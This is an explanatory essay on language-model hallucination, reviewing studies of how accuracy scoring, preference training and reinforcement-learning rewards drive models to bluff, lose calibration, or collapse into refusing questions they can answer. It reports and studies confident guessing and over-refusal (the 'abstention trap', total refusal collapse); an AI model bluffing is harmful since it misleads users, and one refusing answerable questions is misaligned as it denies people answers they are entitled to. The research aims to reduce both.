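Error penalties and open rubrics change tests rather than models, so they can reduce fabrication only if test scores influence how developers build models. Kalai and colleagues go further, claiming that developers in effect optimise scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Suppose two versions of a model have learned the same facts but one guesses more. The one that guesses more gets the higher accuracy score, so the developer keeps it and builds on it, even if nobody wants a model that bluffs.

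The Nature paper supports this claim with the scoring calculation, the benchmark survey and the fact that Google and OpenAI have published their models' results on several of the surveyed benchmarks. This is good evidence that developers watch accuracy scores, but it doesn't show how often a developer has rejected a more cautious version because its accuracy was lower. Three of the paper's four authors have worked at OpenAI, but the paper describes no such decision. Its four-model experiment shows which version of a model would score highest under each rule, but not that past scoring produced the behaviour of today's models.

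Developers evidently respond to other pressures too. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, although accuracy remained the usual headline score, so accuracy scoring may have slowed the improvement but did not prevent it.

### Similar accuracy, different hallucination rates

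The AA-Omniscience results show how much control developers have over guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 91% and 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than either, and its published scores imply a rate of about 86%. Both companies faced the same accuracy leaderboards, so the leaderboards alone cannot explain these differences. Training choices probably explain much of them.

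The comparison cannot show which choices mattered, because the models may differ in their training data, rewards, default settings and ability to judge what they know. It also isn't clear evidence against Kalai and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared after Artificial Analysis had launched a ranking that penalises errors, and Google may have been trying to improve its position on it. If so, the lower rate would support the scoring remedy. If Google was instead responding to customers' complaints, the lower rate would show that developers can curb guessing without a new leaderboard.

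### Raters who prefer confident answers

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. Raters choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give replies that the reward model rates highly. A rater who cannot check a birthday may prefer a specific date to an admission of ignorance. Training on such choices would teach a model to guess even if every public benchmark penalised errors.

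*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites two studies that support this. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that the human choices used in training sometimes favor agreeable or persuasive replies over more truthful ones. In experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024), many users preferred confident falsehoods to explicit admissions of ignorance.

But training on preferences does not always make models bluff. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. In Tülu 3, an open model, abstention on most types of unanswerable question rose after fine-tuning on example replies and again after training on preferences. Commercial developers may use quite different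 preference data, so preference training could still make their chatbots bluff.

### Calibration lost in post-training

Post-training can also damage a model's calibration. OpenAI's 2023 results showed that GPT-4 became less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared base models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning and found a similar loss in open-ended answers.

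A right-or-wrong reward is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a model gives option A a 70% chance of being right and option B 30%. If it picks the options with those probabilities, it earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points on average. If it always picks A, it earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of answering A towards 100%, although A is right only 70% of the time.

Accuracy rises in this example, so a loss of calibration is not by itself evidence of more fabrication. However, the model's output probabilities no longer indicate its uncertainty, so a developer cannot use them to decide when it should abstain.

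### Training that rewards only right answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of such rewards directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. All four models declined fewer unanswerable questions after training. In one test, the share of unanswerable word problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%.

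The team then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Another model had written these versions, for example by deleting a key fact. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", although it had been trained only on mathematics. Its average accuracy on five tests of answerable mathematics was 50%, compared with 53% after the ordinary training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed at 10% and needed 30% unanswerable problems.

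The 99% figure comes from a set with no answerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the model still answered factual questions it could get right. The ordinary training also gave no credit for abstaining and contained no problems designed to be unanswerable, so either or both could have caused the guessing. Even so, before-and-after tests of the same models are better causal evidence than comparisons of different companies' products. They support the main idea behind the scoring remedy, that models guess more when abstaining earns nothing, but the scoring in these tests was the training reward, and a leaderboard affects a model only through its developer's decisions.

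AbstentionBench provides similar evidence. Tülu 3 abstained less after its last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. This is weaker evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models learned from examples of reasoning and not directly from a right-or-wrong reward. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

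The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In such cases the model has useful information about its uncertainty, and training needs to make the final answer reflect it.

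Gaps in training data can affect abstention before any reinforcement learning begins. During fine-tuning on examples, Tülu 3 improved on most types of question but became much worse at abstaining when the context lacked a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures don't describe current systems, but the comparison between training stages is still informative.

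### Mistaking a familiar name for knowledge

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have found another cause. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified internal signals that track whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. By changing these signals, they could make a chat model refuse questions about things it recognised or invent details about things it did not. They first found the signals in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

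Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. The model declines to answer by default, but a "known entity" signal suppresses that default when a question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan. The model declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown person, but when the researchers activated the signal artificially, it answered that Batkin played chess.

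The signal can also misfire on its own if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Such misfires would help explain why, on HalluHard, models abstained less often when asked about real but obscure works than about invented ones.

An error penalty raises the confidence threshold for answering, but in these cases the model has misjudged its chance of being right. A higher threshold helps only if the signal is weaker for half-known names than for well-known ones. It was weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so training may be able to use that difference. But the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and the researchers often had to change the signals by unusually large amounts to affect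 the answer.

Anthropic trained Claude to decline such questions when most leaderboards gave no credit for declining. The resulting model still made errors, some caused by failures of recognition and some by a willingness to guess.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists argue that no training method or incentive can eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that lists every possible model and every possible question. It then defines the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, the answer to question 2 from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

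*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier and stronger result, in which a model errs on infinitely many questions. (The proof of a similar theorem by Mohsin and colleagues contains a slip. It chooses which model to contradict with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model only once. A schedule that keeps returning to every model would fix it.)

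These proofs construct the right answers so that the models get them wrong. They don't show that models must fail this way on facts such as birthdays or drug doses. They also count every reply other than the designated answer, even "I don't know", as a hallucination. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors by abstaining. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts "It can be neither proved nor disproved" as a valid answer to some mathematical questions. It also argues that errors on infinitely many questions can still be extremely rare in use, because people may almost never ask those questions.

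However, a program that never errs must abstain on some questions that have answers. Imamura shows this for statements in a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. No program can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it disproves, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program could search for a proof or disproof, but for some statements the search would never end. Any rule for giving up that avoids errors would also abandon some statements that the theory can settle. The theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often this would happen in practice.

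### Avoiding errors and covering everything

Two related results concern programs that see valid statements from an unknown language and must produce new ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that such a program can eventually stop making errors for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) later proved that for most interesting lists, the program cannot both stop making errors and cover every valid statement.

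An example with numbers in place of statements shows the problem. Either every whole number is valid or exactly one is forbidden, and a program receives valid numbers one at a time. If the program always leaves out the smallest number it has not yet received, it eventually stops producing invalid numbers, but when every number is valid, it is always leaving out a valid one. A program that leaves nothing out covers every valid number but may keep producing the forbidden one. No program can eventually get the set of valid numbers exactly right in every case.

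The theorem counts a program as hallucinating if it has any chance of producing a false statement, so it doesn't imply a high error rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors but still covers at least half of the valid statements in the long run, for any list of languages. The paper also shows that for some collections too large to list, no program can get its error rate below a fixed level, though these collections are mathematical constructions and not models of ordinary questions.

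Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a program can both avoid errors and cover everything if it also sees examples labelled as false. Post-training feedback can supply such labels.

The inevitability argument does hold in a weaker form, because any model that generalises beyond what it has seen will sometimes be wrong, and so will a second model trained to detect its errors. Bowen Xu points out that a model which answered only from memorised records would be little more than a database. Someone who tells a model that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x expects it to work out 1 × 2. Even a model that answers only when its chance of being right is above 99% can be wrong in almost one answer in a hundred. But this doesn't justify answering confidently when the chance of being right is 20%.

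### Which remedy fits which cause

These causes can operate together, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Developers choose versions by accuracy | Add error penalties to the benchmarks they use |
| Raters prefer confident answers | Help raters check facts, and tell them to prefer an honest abstention to a false answer |
| Training rewards only right answers | Reward abstention separately and include unanswerable questions |
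| Post-training damages calibration | Train confidence reports with a proper scoring rule |
| The model mistakes a familiar name for knowledge | Train on real but obscure subjects, and search for evidence before answering |
| Generalisation sometimes fails | Check answers independently where errors are costly |

Developers can apply most of these remedies without waiting for leaderboards to change. But leaderboards affect how much a developer loses by doing so, whatever first caused a model to guess. Adding unanswerable problems lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy in mathematics by about three points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost ten points on SimpleQA with the consistency check. A developer competing on accuracy could fall in the rankings by adopting either.

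## Rewarding "I don't know" in reinforcement learning

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to show it examples. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), one of many papers that build on *R-Tuning* (2023), describes that method in two stages. The developer first finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to those questions and to give the real answer to the others. In the original R-Tuning tests, on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the tuned models were much more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinary models were on all questions.

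The refusals spread to other kinds of questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used factual questions to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, with a version of R-Tuning, then tested it on school arithmetic problems. The original model got 83% of them right, while the tuned one declined 91% and got 2% right. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 82% to 10% after tuning. The labels also go out of date, because they record what the model knew before training and are not updated as it changes.

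Reinforcement learning avoids fixed target replies by rewarding the replies that the model itself writes.

### Scoring a group of eight replies

Most of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each training question, it goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of replies, for example eight.
2. A grader, often another language model, gives each reply a reward.
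3. The program works out each reply's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely. A separate term, the KL penalty, pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

A binary reward uses the same values as binary grading. The usual ternary reward differs only in giving −1 for a wrong answer, which is an error penalty of 1. Take a group with two correct replies, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The ternary rewards have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so an abstention has an advantage of (0 + 0.25)/0.83 = 0.30. The table gives the advantages for this group and two others.

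| Group of eight | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | Binary | 0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| | Ternary | 0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |
| 2 correct, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | Binary | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Ternary | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 0 correct, 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Ternary | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Under the binary reward, abstentions and wrong answers always have the same advantage. When no reply is correct, every reward is equal and the model learns nothing, although this is the kind of question on which it most needs to learn to abstain. Under the ternary reward, abstaining becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. (Wei and colleagues describe every group that contains a correct reply as discouraging abstention, but the second group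 is a counterexample.)

Rewards can only act on replies the model produces. If none of the eight replies is an abstention, the ternary reward has no abstention to reinforce, and if all eight are abstentions, every advantage is zero.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues at the University of Virginia, Meta and the University of Washington trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the ternary reward on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark. They tested the models with and without retrieved documents. Their main measure is the net score, which they call truthfulness. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

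| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The binary reward produced the most accurate model, but that model almost never abstained. The ternary reward lowered accuracy by less than four points and halved the errors. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the ternary-reward model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary-reward model was wrong on nearly all of them. Three graders gave similar net scores, between 35.6 and 39.7.

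Llama improved on the untrained model partly by answering more questions correctly, and the binary result shows that training on right and wrong answers is enough to produce that gain. Without documents, nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. Averaged over four question sets, accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and the error rate from 53.1% to 20.5%.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The neutral reward of 0 had the best net score, at 37.2, compared with 30.8 and 34.7. This is largely expected, because the net score uses the same error penalty that the neutral reward implies. When right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, a reward of r for abstaining sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2, so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a threshold of 75% and an error penalty of 3. At that penalty, the model trained with 0.5 scores 3.1, compared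 with −1.6 for the model trained with 0.

### How much abstaining should earn

A fixed reward can affect models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on medical entrance exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining replies.

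| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 made about a third as many errors as it had before training, and Granite refused every question. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite had answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 68%. A model mostly refused in only two runs, the same two in which the threshold was above the model's starting accuracy. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% abstention is too large to be chance.

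Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University call this kind of failure an "abstention trap". Early in training on hard questions, most of the groups that influence abstention contain only abstentions and wrong answers, and every such group makes abstaining more likely. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed ternary reward and batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All rewards were then equal, so learning stopped.

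Their method, KARL, sets the reward separately for each group of replies. If any reply in the group is correct, correct replies earn 1, and abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. To avoid the trap, training begins with a stage in which half of the questions use a binary reward. When all questions in that stage used the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because no group contained an abstention to reward.

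KARL punishes abstaining whenever at least one reply in a group is correct, which can happen often even when the model is usually wrong. If a model has a 20% chance of being right and attempts a question eight times, at least one answer will be right in 83% of groups. A model trained this way should therefore answer more often, and make more errors, than one trained with the ternary reward. Gao and colleagues found this when they trained Llama on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. The model trained with KARL got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong for the fixed ternary reward. The additional answers were right 60% of the time, so KARL scores higher at error penalties below 1.5 and lower above that.

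For Qwen2.5 7B on the same questions, only 43% of KARL's additional answers were right, and the fixed reward had the better net score, 6.8 to 2.1. Across two models and four question sets, KARL had the higher net score in seven of eight comparisons. It also scored higher in seven of eight on the paper's own reliability score, but the one exception was a different comparison.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make a more gradual adjustment. They add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. In the group with two correct and four wrong answers, p is a third, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to 0.63. In the group with six correct and one wrong, it falls from −0.90 to −1.61. They add this term after dividing by the standard deviation, because changing the reward itself would raise the group average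 on hard questions and so weaken the signal from the few correct replies.

The evidence for TIAR is thin. Pan and colleagues trained each model once, for 20 steps on 656 questions. On AbstentionBench, the Llama model trained with TIAR detected unanswerable questions better than the one trained with the fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the fixed-reward model. An adjustment of 0.3 times the normal size did worse than both the full adjustment and none at all, which suggests that variation between runs may be as large as the effect.

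### Search agents that give up early

An agent that has to search for its answers is especially prone to abstaining, because a refusal takes one short reply and an answer may take many steps. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They first gave abstentions a fixed reward of 0.05, so an answer should be worth attempting whenever its chance of being right is above 5%. Yet an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions. It probably succeeded so rarely at first that abstaining earned more on average, and once it had stopped searching it could not improve.

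Their alternative sets a different reward for abstaining on each question. Before training with abstention, they use an earlier version of the agent to estimate its chance of success, p, on each question. Abstaining then earns 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. At γ = 0.2, answering and abstaining have equal expected rewards when p is about 25%. During training, the program lowers the reward for abstaining if a batch contains more abstentions than expected and raises it if there are fewer.

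With the varying reward at γ = 0.2, an agent first trained on 5,000 example searches got 52.9% of questions right and 27.9% wrong. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it got 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong. The varying reward thus produced about four more correct answers per hundred questions with nearly the same number of errors, which is some of the best evidence that the value of abstaining should depend on the question. It also prevented the collapse in training from scratch, with the agent refusing 25% of questions and answering 46% correctly. However, each new model needs its own estimates of p, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one model.

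An estimate of what a model knows, made before training, can also do harm if nothing corrects it later. In a variant of TruthRL, Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The net score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to labels that did not reflect what the model learned during training.

### Questions that have no answer

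The methods so far deal with questions that have answers the model may not know. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B to decline unanswerable questions and name what is missing. In one example, the task is to find x² + y given that x is positive and cos(arctan(x)) = x, but y is never defined.

The model receives 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it has identified the missing information. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "I don't know" scores −1. The model therefore scores higher by guessing than by abstaining when a question is hard but answerable. This reward teaches the model to notice when a question lacks information, but it doesn't discourage bluffing about facts the model doesn't know, such as an obscure person's birthday.

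After training, the model declined 68% of the unanswerable questions in the researchers' test, up from 9%, and correctly identified what was missing in 55%, up from under 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model from 2025, scored 52% and 47%. Much of this improvement did not require reinforcement learning. With five examples in the prompt, the untrained 3B model declined 59% of the unanswerable questions and correctly identified what was missing in 44%.

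Liang and colleagues found that the model declined 36% of answerable questions without the −1 penalty for needless abstention, compared with 20% with it. Removing the unanswerable questions from training raised accuracy on answerable ones from 57% to 67.5%, but the model then declined only 4% of unanswerable ones.

The next table compares the value each method assigns to an abstention. In the TIAR and search-agent rows, p is the method's estimate of the chance of success.

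| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | When the value changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | Never |
| Abstain-R1 | 1 | 0 | −1 if answerable; 0.3 or 1 if not | Never; labels in the data decide |
| KARL | 1 | −1 | −1 if any reply is correct; otherwise 1 | With every group |
| TIAR | 1 | −1 | 0, with 1 − 2p added to the advantage | With every group |
| Search agents | 1 | 0 | 1 − p^γ, corrected for the refusal rate | With every batch |

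### How a penalty can lead to total refusal

The KL penalty is supposed to stop a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, so it might seem to protect against collapse. In August 2026, Che and colleagues proved that in some conditions it does not. Suppose a model answers with probability a, and a single number v controls that probability, with a = 1/(1 + e^−v). Let m be the average score for answering, v₀ the original value of v, and β the strength of the KL penalty. The two forces on v are

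> push from the reward = a(1 − a) × m
>
> pull towards the original model = a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v)

If answering loses points on average, m is negative and v falls. The push from the reward and the pull back toward v₀ both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and nearly zero below that. Both forces therefore weaken as the model answers less often. The term β(v₀ − v) grows as v falls, but slowly. If answering loses 0.3 points on average and β is 0.01, the forces balance only when v has dropped by 30. A model that began by answering half the time would then answer about once in ten trillion tries.

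This would do little harm if the model stopped answering only the questions it gets wrong, which is roughly what would happen with a separate v for every question. But a real model shares its parameters across questions, so losses on some questions also make it less likely to answer the others. Suppose it gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and the error penalty is 4.5. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on the first kind and loses 3.4 on the second, so answering everything loses almost 1.5 points per question. In a simulation with these numbers and a strong signal of each question's kind, the best policy answered 47% of questions, but the trained model answered none.

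Collapse requires three conditions in the models that Che and colleagues analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the confidence threshold.
- The questions share a signal of limited range, so the model's sense that a question is easy can raise its tendency to answer only so far.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

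A developer could easily miss the problem. As the model stops answering, it stops losing points, so its average reward climbs towards zero and the training curve looks like steady improvement. The model can eventually recover, but this may take far longer than a normal training run.

### How group normalization erases the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation creates another problem once answers become rare. Suppose a group of eight has one answer and seven abstentions, again with a penalty of 4.5. If the answer is right, its reward is 1, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong, its reward is −4.5, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is −2.65, the same size as for a right answer even though the penalty is 4.5 times the reward.

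The two have the same size because a larger penalty also makes the standard deviation larger, so any other penalty would also give −2.65. On average, the update now favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, as if the error penalty were 1. A penalty of 4.5 should put the threshold at 82%, so the update encourages an answer with a 60% chance of being right when it should discourage it.

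This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, normalization changes the speed of learning but not the threshold. On questions between 50% and 82%, the two effects push in opposite directions, and a model with a separate v for each question would settle at roughly one answer per group, so how often it abstains would depend on the group size. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the shifted threshold but does not prevent the collapse.

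### Collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B with short factual questions, including some the model nearly always got right and others it usually got wrong. They limited the first word of each reply to two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalization cannot explain the results.

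On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. In all three repetitions, it stayed near zero until the runs ended at step 8,000. The model hadn't forgotten the answers, since it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to reply. When they repeated the runs without the reward signal from the difficult questions, the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. This is strong evidence that losses on the difficult questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

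A single run on the 7B model went differently. Given the option to abstain, the model initially answered only about half of the questions it could get right. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering, and its median probability of answering stayed near 1 in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many of the questions.

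The proof does not cover ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. It assumes that one set of parameters decides whether to answer and another determines what the answer says, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters for both. The experiments did use ordinary transformers, and those collapsed, but they had to choose at the first word whether to answer. Nobody has tested the theory on refusals that a model phrases freely. Both models tested came from one family, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points.

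Other results fit the theory only in part. Among Jha and colleagues' runs, only the two with mostly refusals meet the first condition. But Llama also started below 50% accuracy on NaturalQuestions, and in Gao and colleagues' main experiment it still answered 46% of the questions after training with the ternary reward, so meeting the condition does not guarantee a collapse. Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoided a collapse because its penalty was 1, which normalization cannot change, and because retrieved documents may have made enough of its training questions answerable. They propose having the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, so that developers can decide at deployment when it should abstain.

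### Better judgement or fewer answers

A model could cut its error rate by refusing questions at random. The share of correct answers among those it withheld would then be the same as among all its answers before. A model with good judgement would withhold mostly wrong ones. The published results allow a rough check by comparing each model with one that had similar training but little or no incentive to abstain. The second and third columns are per hundred questions.

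| Training and test | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Share of withheld answers that were right | Share if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent, γ = 0.2 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 13% | 56% |
| TruthRL, Llama, CRAG with documents | 3.7 | 20.1 | 16% | 60% |
| KARL, Llama, NaturalQuestions | 13.6 | 27.0 | 33% | 56% |
| Ternary reward, Llama, NaturalQuestions | 21.4 | 32.2 | 40% | 56% |
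| Abstain-R1, answerable questions | 10.3 | 9.6 | 52% | 68% |
| Granite 2B, competition mathematics | 31 | 8 | 79% | 66% |

The first two models were clearly good at choosing when to answer. Both could look at documents before deciding, and a missing or irrelevant document is a useful warning. Llama, which relied on memory alone, chose better than chance but much less reliably than the other two. Because the comparisons are between separately trained models, some of the lost correct answers may reflect facts or skills a model never learned, rather than answers it withheld.

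Granite did no better than chance at choosing when to abstain. It had almost never abstained on mathematics before training, so there was nothing for the reward to reinforce, and Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". Random labels can teach a model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to. They report that this training halved the original model's errors and lowered its accuracy by about ten points. But reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning step raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 35% for the version that learned to abstain, though the two runs also used different rewards for abstaining.

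### Whether abstention carries over to new subjects

Models trained with reinforcement learning have done much better on unfamiliar material than those trained with R-Tuning. After training on CRAG, TruthRL's Llama made far fewer errors on three other factual question sets. On school arithmetic, its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly to 84.6%, and it abstained on only 2.7% of problems.

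Gao and colleagues' results, however, suggest that the threshold for answering can end up too high. They trained Llama with the ternary reward on NaturalQuestions and tested it on biomedical questions, where its error rate fell from 44% to 4% but its accuracy also fell, from 56% to 39%. KARL answered 24 more of every hundred biomedical questions than this model did, and 77% of those additional answers were right. The ternary reward was supposed to make answering worthwhile when the chance of being right was above 50%, so the model was too cautious on this new subject. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, the same model lost 11 points of accuracy, but its net score rose from 31 to 35 because its error rate fell by more.

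Abstain-R1 also declined more unanswerable questions on two benchmarks it had not trained on. The share rose from 82% to 91% on one and from 30% to 40% on the other, where refusals of answerable questions also rose from 15% to 17%.

Even a model that judges its own knowledge perfectly would abstain more on some subjects than on others. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent whose reward for abstaining depends on its past success may often refuse questions about minority cultures or in less common languages, where models tend to perform worse. People who ask about those subjects would get fewer false answers but also fewer answers overall.

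## Training models to report how confident they are

Che and colleagues recommend a design in which the model always answers and states its probability of being right, and whoever deploys it sets the threshold for showing the answer. If the model answers "York" with 66% confidence, a quiz app with a threshold of 50% shows the answer, while a reference service with a threshold of 90% shows "I don't know". The same model can serve both, and it doesn't have to follow an instruction about penalties, because ordinary code applies the threshold.

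### A reward for being right and admitting doubt

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced the version that later work usually takes as its baseline. They call it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts the Brier penalty from the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

> reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model must choose among answer A, which has a 70% chance of being right, answer B, which has a 20% chance, and an absurd answer that is certainly wrong. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

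| Answer and reported confidence | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| A, 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| B, 20% | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Absurd answer, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding only correctness gives the model no incentive to report doubt about A, and using only the Brier penalty favours the absurd answer. The combined reward is highest when the model answers A and honestly reports 70% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for any set of candidate answers.

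The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one paragraph from another third, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. A second set of runs used 15,000 mathematics problems. The next table compares models trained with a binary reward and with RLCR. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

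| Training and test questions | Accuracy, binary → RLCR | Calibration error, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics, same kind | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics, five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

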